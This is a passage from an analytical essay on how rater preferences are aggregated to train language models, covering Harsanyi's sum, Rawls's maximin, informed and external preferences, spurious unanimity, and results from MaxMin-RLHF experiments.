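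Combining judgments also requires different mathematics. Suppose raters are deciding which of two answers is correct, each answer is equally likely to be correct beforehand, and the raters make mistakes independently. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If raters differ in accuracy, the best rule gives each a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is their chance of being right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The more accurate rater should therefore outweigh five of the less accurate ones if they all disagree with that rater, but not six.

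These weights don't depend on what anyone stands to gain, as Harsanyi's sum does, or on who is worst off. Applying the worst-group objective to a factual question could be dangerous. Suppose group 1's raters know that two medicines are harmful in combination, while group 2's raters think they are safe and find the warning annoying. A model that always gives the warning gets a low score from group 2, so it can do better on the worst-group objective by sometimes leaving the warning out. That could harm members of group 2 who take the medicines together.

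Pooling everyone's labels has a similar weakness. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. That may be a good way to settle the tone of an answer, but on a factual question it could reward a vague answer that neither side minds.

### What a person can decide behind the veil

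In Harsanyi's thought experiment, and in Rawls's as Harsanyi describes it, people behind the veil think about their own prospects. This fits ratings that mean "this serves me better," because someone who might turn out to be any of a model's users can consider what each answer would do for them in each user's position.

Tastes fit these theories less well. Harsanyi's observer takes on other people's tastes, so even a taste for cheerful openings counts, though probably not for much. But Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that tastes alone have little moral force. Preferring books to gymnastics doesn't mean you should skip exercise, and it doesn't entitle you to more public money for libraries. Satisfying a taste can increase someone's welfare, but then the welfare matters rather than the taste, and satisfying even a strong taste might add little to it.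 Rawls's parties don't know their own tastes, so they can't use them to choose between principles.

When raters are estimating a fact, the veil of ignorance doesn't help decide whose answer to follow. Suppose 60% of raters think two medicines are safe together and 40% think they aren't. Someone with an equal chance of being each rater has a 60% chance of believing the medicines are safe, but that doesn't make it 60% likely that they are. Whichever they believe, they would be better off with a model that answers correctly. People behind the veil could easily agree on that, but neither Harsanyi's argument nor Rawls's provides a way to find the correct answer among conflicting labels.

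Ethical judgments are harder to place. A rater who marks an answer down because it helps a user lie to their employer usually isn't reporting an effect on their own life. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, remarks that a utilitarian who counts people's moral and political convictions becomes partly a pollster, asking what others believe is right instead of working out what is right. There may be good democratic reasons to let people's convictions influence a model they all use. But those reasons concern who should have the authority to decide, and imagining living each person's life doesn't settle that.

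### Which preferences Harsanyi would count

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi argues that a person's utility should represent their informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A, and Harsanyi counts only that preference when adding up utilities. A rater who prefers a well-written answer recommending B makes the same mistake as Ron, and a reward model trained on that rating learns the mistake.

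Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences. These include compulsions and preferences that people pretend to have because they seem sophisticated, sometimes until they believe they really have them. Paid raters may do something similar by choosing the answer that looks more expert, or the one they expect their employer to like.

Harsanyi suggests inferring someone's informed preferences from their other preferences and from what well-informed people choose. A developer could check the facts in both of the answers that raters compare, show raters any errors and ask them to choose again. This takes more work than collecting a single click and gives the developer some power over the result. Harsanyi admits that anyone who estimates another person's informed preferences has to rely on their own information, which may be wrong.

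Harsanyi allows us to correct people's beliefs but not their aims. He describes Peter, a gifted young man who chooses to become a historian instead of a mathematician. An observer can say that Peter misjudged his abilities or the job market, but not that he chose wrongly because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable. By the same standard, a developer could disregard a preference for an answer that gives the wrong dose, but not a preference for religious consolation.

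Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice for a different reason, since a malicious person may be well informed. Chang quotes him as arguing that utilitarian obligations come from general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else. Malicious people still belong to the moral community, and their other preferences count as much as anyone's.

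### Preferences about other people

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further in 1977. He distinguished personal preferences, about what people get themselves, from external preferences, about what others get. In his example, a white applicant to a segregated law school might support segregation because it improves their own chances, a personal preference, or because they despise Black people, an external one. Dworkin argued that utilitarians should ignore all external preferences. He said that counting them is a form of double counting, because a person's success then depends on how much other people like them as well as on competing needs.

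Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives a numerical example that makes the charge more precise. Person 1 cares only about their own welfare. Person 2 also cares about person 1, so their preference score is their own welfare plus half of person 1's. The products and minimums are additions to Ng's figures:

| Option and measure | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
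|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, by welfare | 2 | 7 | **9** | **14** | 2 |
| y, by welfare | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| x, by preference | 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| y, by preference | 6 | 5 | **11** | **30** | **5** |

Adding up welfare selects x, while adding up preference scores selects y, because the second method counts person 1's welfare one and a half times. Person 2 prefers x and loses it only because they are kind. Multiplying the preference scores or comparing the lowest ones doesn't solve the problem, since both methods also select y.

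The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin that leaving out external preferences is undercounting, because the people who hold them get less than a full say. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, and Dworkin later said he had meant it only as a summary of his argument. Ng's table doesn't fully answer Hart either, because someone who thinks every preference deserves a say, whatever it is about, could accept that the two sums can differ and still choose y.

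Chang has a better reason for the exclusion. The sum is attractive largely because it gives everyone equal concern, and a preference for some people to matter less than others contradicts that. This argument seems convincing for contempt, but less obviously so for affection. Harsanyi originally included people's concern for their family and friends, but by 1992 he wanted to leave all external preferences out of the social total.

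Ng thinks this goes too far. Suppose a lottery will decide whether S or M dies. S has no close friends, while M has many relatives who would grieve. Their grief is suffering, so it should count. But Ng would exclude a bare preference that someone else do well, when it has no effect on how one's own life goes.

The distinction matters for ratings on controversial subjects. Suppose ten people rate an answer about contraception, and refusing to answer scores 0 for everyone. Six would find the answer useful and score it 1. The other four have no use for it but object to anyone receiving it, so they score it −2. The total is −2, so the sum objective favours refusing. Without the objections, the total would be 6. If the developer treats the four objectors as a group, the worst-group objective also favours refusing, even if they are only four people out of a million. Chang would still count a rater's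 wish not to see such material in answers to their own questions. A label that records only which answer is better can't distinguish that wish from a wish to control what other people read.

Excluding all external preferences would discard most harmlessness ratings, though, because they are about other people. A rater who rejects instructions for secretly tracking someone's phone is usually thinking of the phone's owner. If the developer discards that rating, the data may contain nothing that protects the owner. It seems better to treat the rating as evidence about the owner's interests and to count those interests once. But this turns the rating into a judgment, so its weight should depend on how well the rater understands the harm.

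### A low reward and the least advantaged

Rawls avoids some of these difficulties by comparing people's primary goods instead of their satisfaction. As Fleurbaey and colleagues explain, he wanted citizens to be free to form and revise their own ideas of a good life, so society shouldn't use any one of those ideas to compare how successful citizens are.

A group that gives low rewards is therefore not necessarily the least advantaged. Suppose lawyers with high standards give a model's legal answers an average reward of 2, while people who can't afford a lawyer give them 5, perhaps because their alternative is no advice at all. Even if these numbers are comparable, the worst-group objective would adapt the model to the lawyers. Rawls's difference principle gives priority to the people with the least income and opportunity, who here are probably the ones who can't afford a lawyer.

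Low rewards can still be a useful warning. If a group gives low rewards because the model makes more mistakes in the group's language, its members lack something they need whatever their aims. A developer would have to find out why the rewards are low before citing Rawls as a reason to raise them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest another way to give some people priority. To judge whether an output is harmful, a developer might choose raters from among those the harm would affect most or, when people disagree strongly, follow whoever objects most. They suggest this partly because people who suffer a harm tend to know more about it. That is a good reason to trust them about that harm, whether or not they are the worst off, but it isn't a reason to give them priority on other questions.

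### When people agree for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes that the social ranking respects unanimity. This assumption can fail when people have different beliefs, even though it looks like the least controversial part of the argument.

Suppose two neighbours disagree about the boundary between their gardens, and a model advises them to go to court. The winner would gain 1 and the loser would lose 3, because the legal fees are high. If they leave things as they are, both get 0. Let s be the state in which the judge decides for neighbour 1. Each neighbour is 90% sure of winning, so neighbour 1 gives s a probability of 0.9 and neighbour 2 gives it 0.1.

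| | If s is true | If s is false | What that neighbour expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour 1 | +1 | −3 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = **+0.6** |
| Neighbour 2 | −3 | +1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = **+0.6** |
| Total | **−2** | **−2** | |

Both neighbours would rate the advice above leaving things as they are. The advice also scores higher on the sum, Nash and worst-group objectives, because each neighbour expects 0.6 instead of 0. Yet together they will lose 2, whatever the judge decides.

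Mongin calls it spurious unanimity when people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end a traditional way of life, which they would welcome. The others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge not to affect it. Mongin thinks an organisation deciding whether to fund the bridge should give their agreement no weight, because only people's reasons could justify the project and here those reasons conflict. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives a starker example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident of winning.

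The philosopher John Broome objects to the unanimity premise more generally. In a 1991 passage reproduced in *Pareto principle*, he calls it "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences to what is good. Broome thinks we should either link preferences to what ought to happen, as democracy does, or link what is good for individuals to what is good overall. The neighbours have a right to go to court if they both want to, but going to court isn't necessarily good for them.

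### What differing beliefs do to the aggregation theorem

In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that, in general, a group that combines its members' probabilities separately from their utilities can't always respect unanimous preferences unless it lets one member dictate. Mongin later proved similar results for an observer who follows the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

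Suppose an observer adds up the two neighbours' utilities with nonnegative weights and gives s a probability of p. Then p must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Otherwise, the observer would accept some bet with the same payoffs for both neighbours that both would reject, or reject one that both would accept.

If the loser's loss rises from 3 to 8.9, each neighbour still expects a gain of 0.9 − 0.89 = 0.01, so both still want to go to court. If p is 0.8, the observer expects neighbour 1 to lose 0.98 and neighbour 2 to lose 6.92, so no choice of weights makes going to court the better option. As the loss approaches 9, this becomes true for every p between 0.1 and 0.9.

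That leaves only the two endpoints. If p is 0.9, the observer agrees that neighbour 1 can expect to gain 0.01, but expects neighbour 2 to lose 7.91. To approve of going to court, the observer must give neighbour 1 more than 791 times the weight of neighbour 2, and the required ratio grows without bound as the loss approaches 9. So the observer can respect every unanimous preference only by adopting one neighbour's probabilities and giving the other neighbour no weight. If the observer must also approve of any change that benefits one neighbour and leaves the other indifferent, no observer can meet both requirements, because one who gives a neighbour no weight won't approve of a change that benefits only that neighbour.

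This doesn't refute Harsanyi's theorem. His gambles were like coin tosses, with probabilities everyone accepts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list shared beliefs among the theorem's requirements. So a developer can't use the theorem to justify adding up ratings of legal, medical or financial advice if the raters disagree about what the advice will lead to.

Harsanyi's account of informed preferences avoids this problem. The observer uses their own probabilities to judge what would be good for each person, so they expect neighbour 1 to gain 4p − 3 and neighbour 2 to gain 1 − 4p. The total is −2 for every value of p, so the observer opposes going to court even though both neighbours want to. This seems right, but the observer respects unanimity only among informed preferences, and the developer has to supply the information.

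One practical response is to handle facts and values separately. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares two ways of doing this or not doing it. The first trains a system to predict accurate probabilities and applies preferences afterwards, while the second builds the preferences into the training. He proves that under certain conditions the first is never worse, because the second can destroy information that someone may need later. An exception is when people find the probabilities too difficult to use. The neighbours, for example, could use a model to learn how often such claims succeed and what they cost. If both then thought their chances were even, each would expect to lose 1 by going to court, and they would no longer agree to go.

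Agreement can mislead even when the only question is factual. Mongin describes an urn in which few of the balls are white, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each must have drawn a white ball and assumed that the other didn't. An observer who works this out knows that the total is two, which is even, contrary to what both people think.

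Similarly, two raters might each find one mistake in a long report, assume it is the only one, and judge the report reliable enough. If they found different mistakes, a developer who reads their comments could reasonably overrule them both.

### Raters and the people a model affects

Harsanyi's observer might be anyone in the society, but raters are usually a small group hired by a developer. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise from them to a much broader population of users. Hiring a more representative group would help, but a model also affects people who don't use it.

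Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most of them say yes. Suppose nine users would each gain 1, while the author of the stories would lose 20. The total is 9 for the users but −11 for everyone. No formula that uses only the users' scores can correct this, because those scores don't include the author's loss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. They also warn that if most raters don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, giving every rater equal weight will produce a model that harms the people those raters overlook.

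A developer could reply that ratings are good enough for many of the requests people make of models. Someone who wants a recipe, a spreadsheet formula or a better cover letter bears most of the consequences of the answer. A rater can imagine having made the same request and say which answer they would prefer. Here, an answer that serves the user better is usually also one that they like and judge to be correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support this reply by distinguishing the procedure a developer follows from the standard that makes an outcome right. A developer can believe that the right outcome is the one with the most total welfare, and use ratings as an imperfect measure of that welfare.

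This is a reasonable defence of using ratings for personal help, provided that raters can tell what would help, but sometimes they can't. A job applicant might enjoy being told that their cover letter is excellent when they need to hear that it is too long, and a rater who spends two minutes on the task may react the same way. Harsanyi's discussion of addiction suggests that what people want after carefully considering the facts is a better test than their first reaction. For personal advice, a developer could ask users a few weeks later whether it helped. By then, the person with the parking fine would know whether the appeal had succeeded.

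## Whether a model's behaviour has the stakes and scope the arguments assume

Harsanyi and Rawls were concerned with people's whole lives, whereas a poor cover letter from a language model might keep someone from getting a job. Rawls defended maximin only where the chooser can't estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, the cautious option guarantees something quite satisfactory, and the other options could turn out to be intolerable. Few requests to a language model meet all three conditions, but those that do include some of the most important uses of AI.

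### What a developer knows about the chances

Rawls's parties don't know how many people occupy each position in society, but a developer can count its raters, survey its users and record which languages they write in. If 8% of users write in Portuguese, someone with an equal chance of being any user has an 8% chance of being one of them. A developer with such figures can use Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances and has less reason to act as if the chances were unknown.

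The figures go out of date quickly, though. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. A count made in September would have missed at least a sixth of those users.

A developer may also know the size of a group without knowing what will happen to its members. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's reward to an incomplete contract, one that can't cover every situation that will arise. One of its examples is a model that assesses a patient's symptoms without a full medical history. A developer might know that 5% of users have heart disease but not know how often a reassuring answer about chest pain keeps one of them from seeking care. This is much closer to the ignorance Rawls described.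 But unlike Rawls's parties, the developer can reduce it by having doctors review a sample of answers before release.

### Small losses and the option to leave

When someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, the worst outcome is a slightly annoying answer. Every option is satisfactory, so Rawls's reason for preparing for the worst, that some outcomes would be intolerable, doesn't apply.

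Milder forms of caution also matter less when the stakes are small. In the earlier calculations, a chooser with a degree of caution γ of 3 preferred R, because the chooser would have nothing beyond the scores under P, Q and R. Suppose instead that everyone already has 100 units of well-being and the policies only add to it. P then gives the two groups 110 and 101, Q gives them 107 and 103, and R gives them both 104. To a chooser with the same degree of caution, P is now worth a guaranteed 105.2 units, Q 104.9 and R 104. This chooser picks P, as Harsanyi's observer would, while someone who follows maximin still picks R.

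Users who dislike a model can often switch to another, which limits how much any policy can harm them. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reports that Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July 2026, and links ChatGPT's slower growth in late 2025 to a backlash against a new model, GPT-5. About one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for it, based on totals in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, so most can leave without cancelling a subscription.

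Suppose another company's model would give either group a score of 3. If the developer trains P, group 2 switches to that model and gets 3 instead of 1. The groups end up with 10 and 3, which is better than Q for group 1 and just as good for group 2, so the developer no longer has a reason to choose Q as a compromise.

Switching to a rival helps only if the rival is different. If every large developer pools labels from similar raters, group 2 may find that all the alternatives also score 1. People must also notice that something is wrong before they leave. A reader can tell that an answer is too long, but a patient may not know that it gives the wrong dose.

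### Serious advice, and decisions about other people

Advice about health or law can lead to harms that few people would risk for a slightly better average outcome. A tenant who is given the wrong deadline may lose their home, and a patient who stays at home with chest pain may die.

It is less clear that the worst-group objective guarantees a satisfactory outcome in these cases, because the highest minimum available may still be bad. A model that sends everyone with chest pain to a doctor provides a good minimum where medical care is free, but it does much less for someone who can't afford a doctor. Rawls's argument for caution is therefore weaker when people can't afford care, although the danger is just as great.

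Many of the people with the most to lose from a model's behaviour aren't its users. OpenAI's models reach more than two million businesses, as CTV News reported in July 2026, and those businesses' customers and job applicants usually can't choose a different model. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) lists decisions that algorithms already influenced, including bail and parole, eligibility for welfare, access to public housing, and loans. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds educational opportunities, and argues that selecting the criteria for allocating them is a judgment about justice rather than a technical step.

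*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models distribute opportunities. Each model assigned a long series of questions, each representing a chance to work, to 12 recipients of differing ability. The researchers measured efficiency as correct answers divided by cost, and equality on a scale where 1 means that everyone received the same number of questions. The models scored between 0.42 and 0.64 for equality, while random assignment scored 0.82. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models favour efficiency and produce severe inequality as a result.

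Their efficiency figures cast doubt on that description. A simple rule that chose among the recipients with the best records reached an efficiency of 122, while none of the models exceeded 70. Another rule, which gave each question to whoever had received the fewest, beat one of the models, Grok 4, on both equality and efficiency. So some of the inequality didn't produce the higher total that would justify it to a utilitarian. The recipients were themselves small language models, and the allocators date from 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence of how current systems treat people. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume an allocator follows any recognisable principle.

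### When losses even out over many requests

Most users send a model many requests, so someone who loses one disagreement may win the next. Whether this removes the gamble behind the veil of ignorance depends on how the losses are spread among users.

Suppose each person sends 1,000 prompts, and each answer has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to them and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Each person's expected average is +0.2. The standard deviation of a single answer is √(1 − 0.2²), or 0.98, so if the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 0.98/√1,000, or about 0.03. About 95% of people end up between +0.14 and +0.26. The chance of an average below zero is less than one in ten billion, so probably none of 1.2 billion users would have one.

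In this situation, a policy that raises the sum also raises almost everyone's own average, so Harsanyi's observer and someone who plans for the worst position would mostly agree.

Now suppose that the same 40% of people lose every time. They average −1, and everyone else averages +1. The overall average is still +0.2, so the sum objective treats the two situations as equally good. But someone behind the veil has a 40% chance of losing on every prompt, and sending more prompts does nothing to reduce it. The table also shows two cases in between:

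| How often the 60% and the 40% win | Average for the 60% | Average for the 40% | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 65% and 52.5% | +0.3 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| 90% and 15% | +0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 100% and 0% | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

The smaller group can lose more often than the larger one and still gain overall, as long as its members win more than half the time.

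Who loses out depends partly on what people disagree about. Anyone can write an ambiguous prompt, so losses from misunderstandings should be spread fairly widely. But a person's language, religion or preference for short answers stays with them, so a model that always follows the majority will repeatedly disappoint the same people. Letting users set the length of answers would solve part of this problem with almost no effect on anyone else.

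A developer could also spread losses deliberately. If the model followed the 40% group's preference on a random 40% of prompts, the larger group would average +0.2 and the smaller one −0.2. The overall average would fall from +0.2 to +0.04, but the smaller group's average would rise by 0.8. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* makes a related case for randomness in algorithmic decisions, drawing on John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Randomness could suit disagreements about taste, but on a factual question it would mean knowingly giving some people the wrong answer.

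Averaging over many answers doesn't protect a person from a large enough loss. Suppose one answer in 100,000 does additional harm worth −1,000. The overall average falls only from 0.20 to 0.19, but a person who sends 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of receiving such an answer, which would lower their own average to about −0.8. If 1.2 billion people each sent that many prompts, this would happen to about 12 million of them.

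Serving so many people with one model also makes their losses less independent. A mistake in a widely used model can affect everyone who describes the same symptoms, whereas doctors in different towns make different mistakes.

### Whether AI belongs to the basic structure

The difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, and high stakes alone don't make a system part of that structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an institution must be both profoundly influential and necessary for social cooperation to count. Every lasting society needs rules of property, for instance, but many manage without religion, so Rawls left religion out despite its influence.

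A general-purpose chatbot seems to fail this test for the same reason. A billion users are good evidence that it has influence, but not that societies need it, since they cooperated well enough before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Gabriel makes the narrower claim that an AI system becomes part of the basic structure when it changes how institutions such as courts and welfare agencies work, because these institutions consist of people and technology working together. Gabriel argues that principles of justice apply to such systems because they profoundly affect people's life chances and because they affect what Rawls called background justice. Many individually fair transactions can add up to inequalities that leave some people unable to refuse whatever terms the rich offer them. Institutions have to counteract this, and algorithms that decide who gets credit or welfare now influence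 whether they succeed.

Gabriel argues that algorithmic systems change the practices they become part of. For example, a credit-scoring system that labels someone a risk raises the price of their loan, which makes them more likely to default. This is his reply to the possible objection that an algorithm only does what a clerk used to do, and that nobody applies the difference principle to a clerk's work.

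If Gabriel is right, the difference principle requires a welfare system to make the worst-off as well off as any alternative design would, which is more demanding than leaving them no worse off than before. A defender of Rawls could reply that the principle judges the basic structure as a whole, so taxes and benefits might make up for a system that does less for the poor. Gabriel responds that some effects are hard to repair, especially damage to self-respect. That seems right about a welfare system that treats claimants as suspects, but less so about a lending system that slightly overprices loans, because money could compensate the borrower.

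*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) raises two further objections. The first is that researchers who cite Rawls use principles meant only for institutions to criticise particular actions. The second is that Rawls described his account as ideal theory, not as a guide to present-day conditions. Gabriel's view of institutions largely answers the first, at least for systems that a court or agency relies on.

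The point about ideal theory is harder to answer. A developer can't assume, as Rawls did, that everyone already has equal liberties and fair opportunity, which take priority over the difference principle. If a bail system makes more mistakes about Black defendants, it violates their equal standing before the law. The developer should correct that before asking which design most benefits the worst-off. The worst-group objective doesn't distinguish between violating a group's equal standing and failing to benefit the worst-off.

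Gabriel is less certain that the principles extend to AI outside the main institutions, and calls the case for applying them to search and recommendation systems somewhat inconclusive. These systems probably have profound effects, but their role in background justice is unclear. Justice would still limit what they may do. Rawls, for instance, didn't count the media as part of the basic structure, but thought they must not undermine citizens' fair share of political influence. A chatbot could be subject to similar limits without having to maximise anything for the worst-off.

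### Negotiated norms in place of a formula

Some researchers think that developers shouldn't be choosing between aggregation objectives at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each AI system with norms for its role that the people it affects have negotiated or would accept. For example, an assistant should avoid harmful language, and a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. People can agree on such rules even if they have no common scale for ranking outcomes.

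Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that maximising everyone's combined preferences is computationally intractable and would concentrate immense power. These objections are strong against a single AI system that plans for all of humanity, but much weaker against a developer who uses a formula to train one chatbot among many.

People may also fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that where a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own. This works well for the user who writes about a loss, since one person can use a model that offers religious consolation and another a secular one, but it doesn't work for a welfare agency that needs the same rules for everybody. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree on, but then someone has to predict what they would agree on.

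In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin, Zhi-Xuan, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) suggest defining the ideal agreement by a formula, the Nash objective, which measures each person's gain from what they would get without cooperating. Because calculating the ideal agreement is usually impractical, they want models to follow ordinary rules in routine cases and simulate a negotiation in unusual or important ones.

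The researchers tried this on 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent may open a colleague's protected file when the colleague is unreachable. In half of the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. Models prompted to simulate a negotiation were almost always right, while models prompted to follow rules did badly on that harder half. However, the researchers had used the ideal bargain to decide which answers were correct, so the experiment shows that models can apply the method but does not show that the method gives fair answers.

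In their 2026 commentary *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin recommend modifying resource-rational contractualism to centre on impartial deliberation. Bargaining rewards people for having good alternatives to an agreement, and impartial deliberation could avoid this. But impartial people still need a way to settle conflicts of interest, which is the problem Harsanyi and Rawls were trying to solve. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), the theory's proponents respond to 27 commentaries, including this one, and revise some of their ideas.

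### Comparing individual objections

*Bounded Morality* (2026) represents contractualism, the view that we should act in ways we can justify to each person affected, by the lowest total welfare of any individual. Applied to the two groups, that formula selects R. But *If Contractualism, Then AMF* describes many contractualists as comparing individuals' claims in pairs, without adding them together. A claim's strength can depend on how much the person stands to lose, which the formula leaves out, as well as on how badly off they are.

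This table shows what each group loses under each policy, compared with the policy that suits it best:

| Policy | Group 1's loss | Group 2's loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 3 | **3** |
| Q | 3 | 1 | **3** |
| R | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If only the size of the loss matters, P and Q tie, and R faces the strongest objection. If a loss counts for somewhat more when a person has less, group 2's objection to P is stronger than group 1's objection to Q, which makes Q the easiest policy to justify. So contractualism needn't lead to the worst-group objective, but it still requires comparing one group's losses with the other's. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) offers a formal way to compare the strength of such objections, but identifies only one earlier theoretical model of contractualism for AI and one attempt to implement it.

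Comparing objections in pairs also makes the size of each group irrelevant, which can be hard to accept. Suppose a warning slightly annoys a billion people and saves one person from a serious injury. No one person's annoyance outweighs the injury, so on this view the model should give the warning, and the same reasoning would justify warnings in almost every answer. A contractualist can reply that each user may object to all the warnings together, which burden them much more than any single warning does.

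The number of users can still matter for another reason. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (2025) argues that contractualism concerns what we can justify to actual people, so it must distinguish a position that somebody certainly occupies from one that may be empty. A harm that affects one user in a million will probably affect nobody at a clinic with 1,000 patients. Among 1.2 billion users it would affect about 1,200, so the developer can be practically certain that someone has a strong objection.

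### Fair processes

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that developers should align AI with principles that result from a fair process. They object that telling a system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when it affects several parties. They also argue that neither standard adequately addresses the need to justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects, who may have very different beliefs about value.

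Any such process needs a way to end disagreements. If participants vote on each principle and the same 60% always agree, the other 40% lose every time, as they did with the 1,000 prompts. If everyone has a veto, a group that benefits from the existing arrangement can block every change. Gabriel and Keeling's approach therefore moves the problem of aggregation to an earlier stage. That may still be an improvement, because participants can correct one another's mistakes and explain why something matters to them, which raters can't do by choosing between two outputs. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) takes a step in this direction by learning principles from people's reasons. It evaluates those principles partly by Rawls's idea that a constitution should be acceptable to everyone it governs.

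Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov doubt that existing methods can meet that standard. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), which the research group MINT summarises, they argue that none of crowdsourcing, RLHF or a written constitution gives morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree. A better aggregation objective wouldn't fully answer them, because even if Harsanyi or Rawls was right about which principle people should choose, that wouldn't by itself give a company the authority to choose it for them.

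## What the three objectives do to trained models, and how their authors justify them

Researchers have already trained models with several aggregation objectives. They usually compare their methods with standard RLHF, which pools everyone's labels into one reward model. In these experiments, pooling fairly consistently serves minorities badly. The experiments provide much less evidence about what should replace it, because they rarely compare the sum, Nash and worst-group objectives on the same set of separately learned rewards.

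### Training for the group with the lowest reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the worst-group method that later work builds on. Developers don't need to know in advance which raters belong together. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each reward model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each stage of training the language model, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

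As moral justification, Chakraborty and colleagues cite Sen's account of the egalitarian rule that society should maximise the minimum utility of all individuals, but they do not argue for the rule themselves. They argue against pooling by proving that a pooled reward model leaves a gap between what a group gets and the best it could get, and that the minimum size of this gap grows with the share of raters outside the group. Other things being equal, this minimum is 1.8 times as large for a group with 10% of the raters as for one with 50%.

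They first tested the method by training GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of raters preferred more positive reviews and 20% preferred shorter ones. The pooled method produced positive reviews but did not account for the minority's preference for brevity, while the worst-group method produced reviews that were both positive and short. But a review can easily be both, so the two groups' preferences hardly conflicted, and any of the three objectives might have led to the same result.

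A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating raters with different preferences. The table gives the results for one of three datasets. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by a group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Training | Reward accuracy, group A | Reward accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
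| Pooled, equal groups | 67% | 70% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Worst-group | – | – | 57.5% | **60.0%** |

When group A had ten raters for every one in group B, the pooled reward model predicted group B's choices correctly only 42% of the time, worse than chance. After training on that reward, the model's answers for group B usually lost to the original model's, so preference training seems to have made the model worse for that group.

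Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so chance could easily move it by ten points. Still, group B did better under the worst-group method than under every pooled model in all three datasets, though the size of the improvement is less certain. The worst-group model appears to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the model in the first row. Group B's win rate was 8 points higher than under that model in this dataset and 2 to 3 points higher in the other two.

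Group A also gained slightly in all three. This is surprising for a method meant to put the lowest score first, even at the expense of the total. If the researchers had maximised both objectives exactly on the same scores, the worst-group objective couldn't have produced a higher average than maximising the sum. The pooled model was therefore probably not maximising the sum, and much of the improvement may come from keeping the groups' labels apart. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) fits this explanation. It changes only the reward-learning stage, in a controlled setting, and traces the poor results for minority groups to a single averaged objective.

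### When the worst-off group is small

Giving priority to the worst-off group does little to help it if the developer doesn't know what the group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the worst-group method brought the minority's scores close to the majority's only once the minority made up about 20% of the data.

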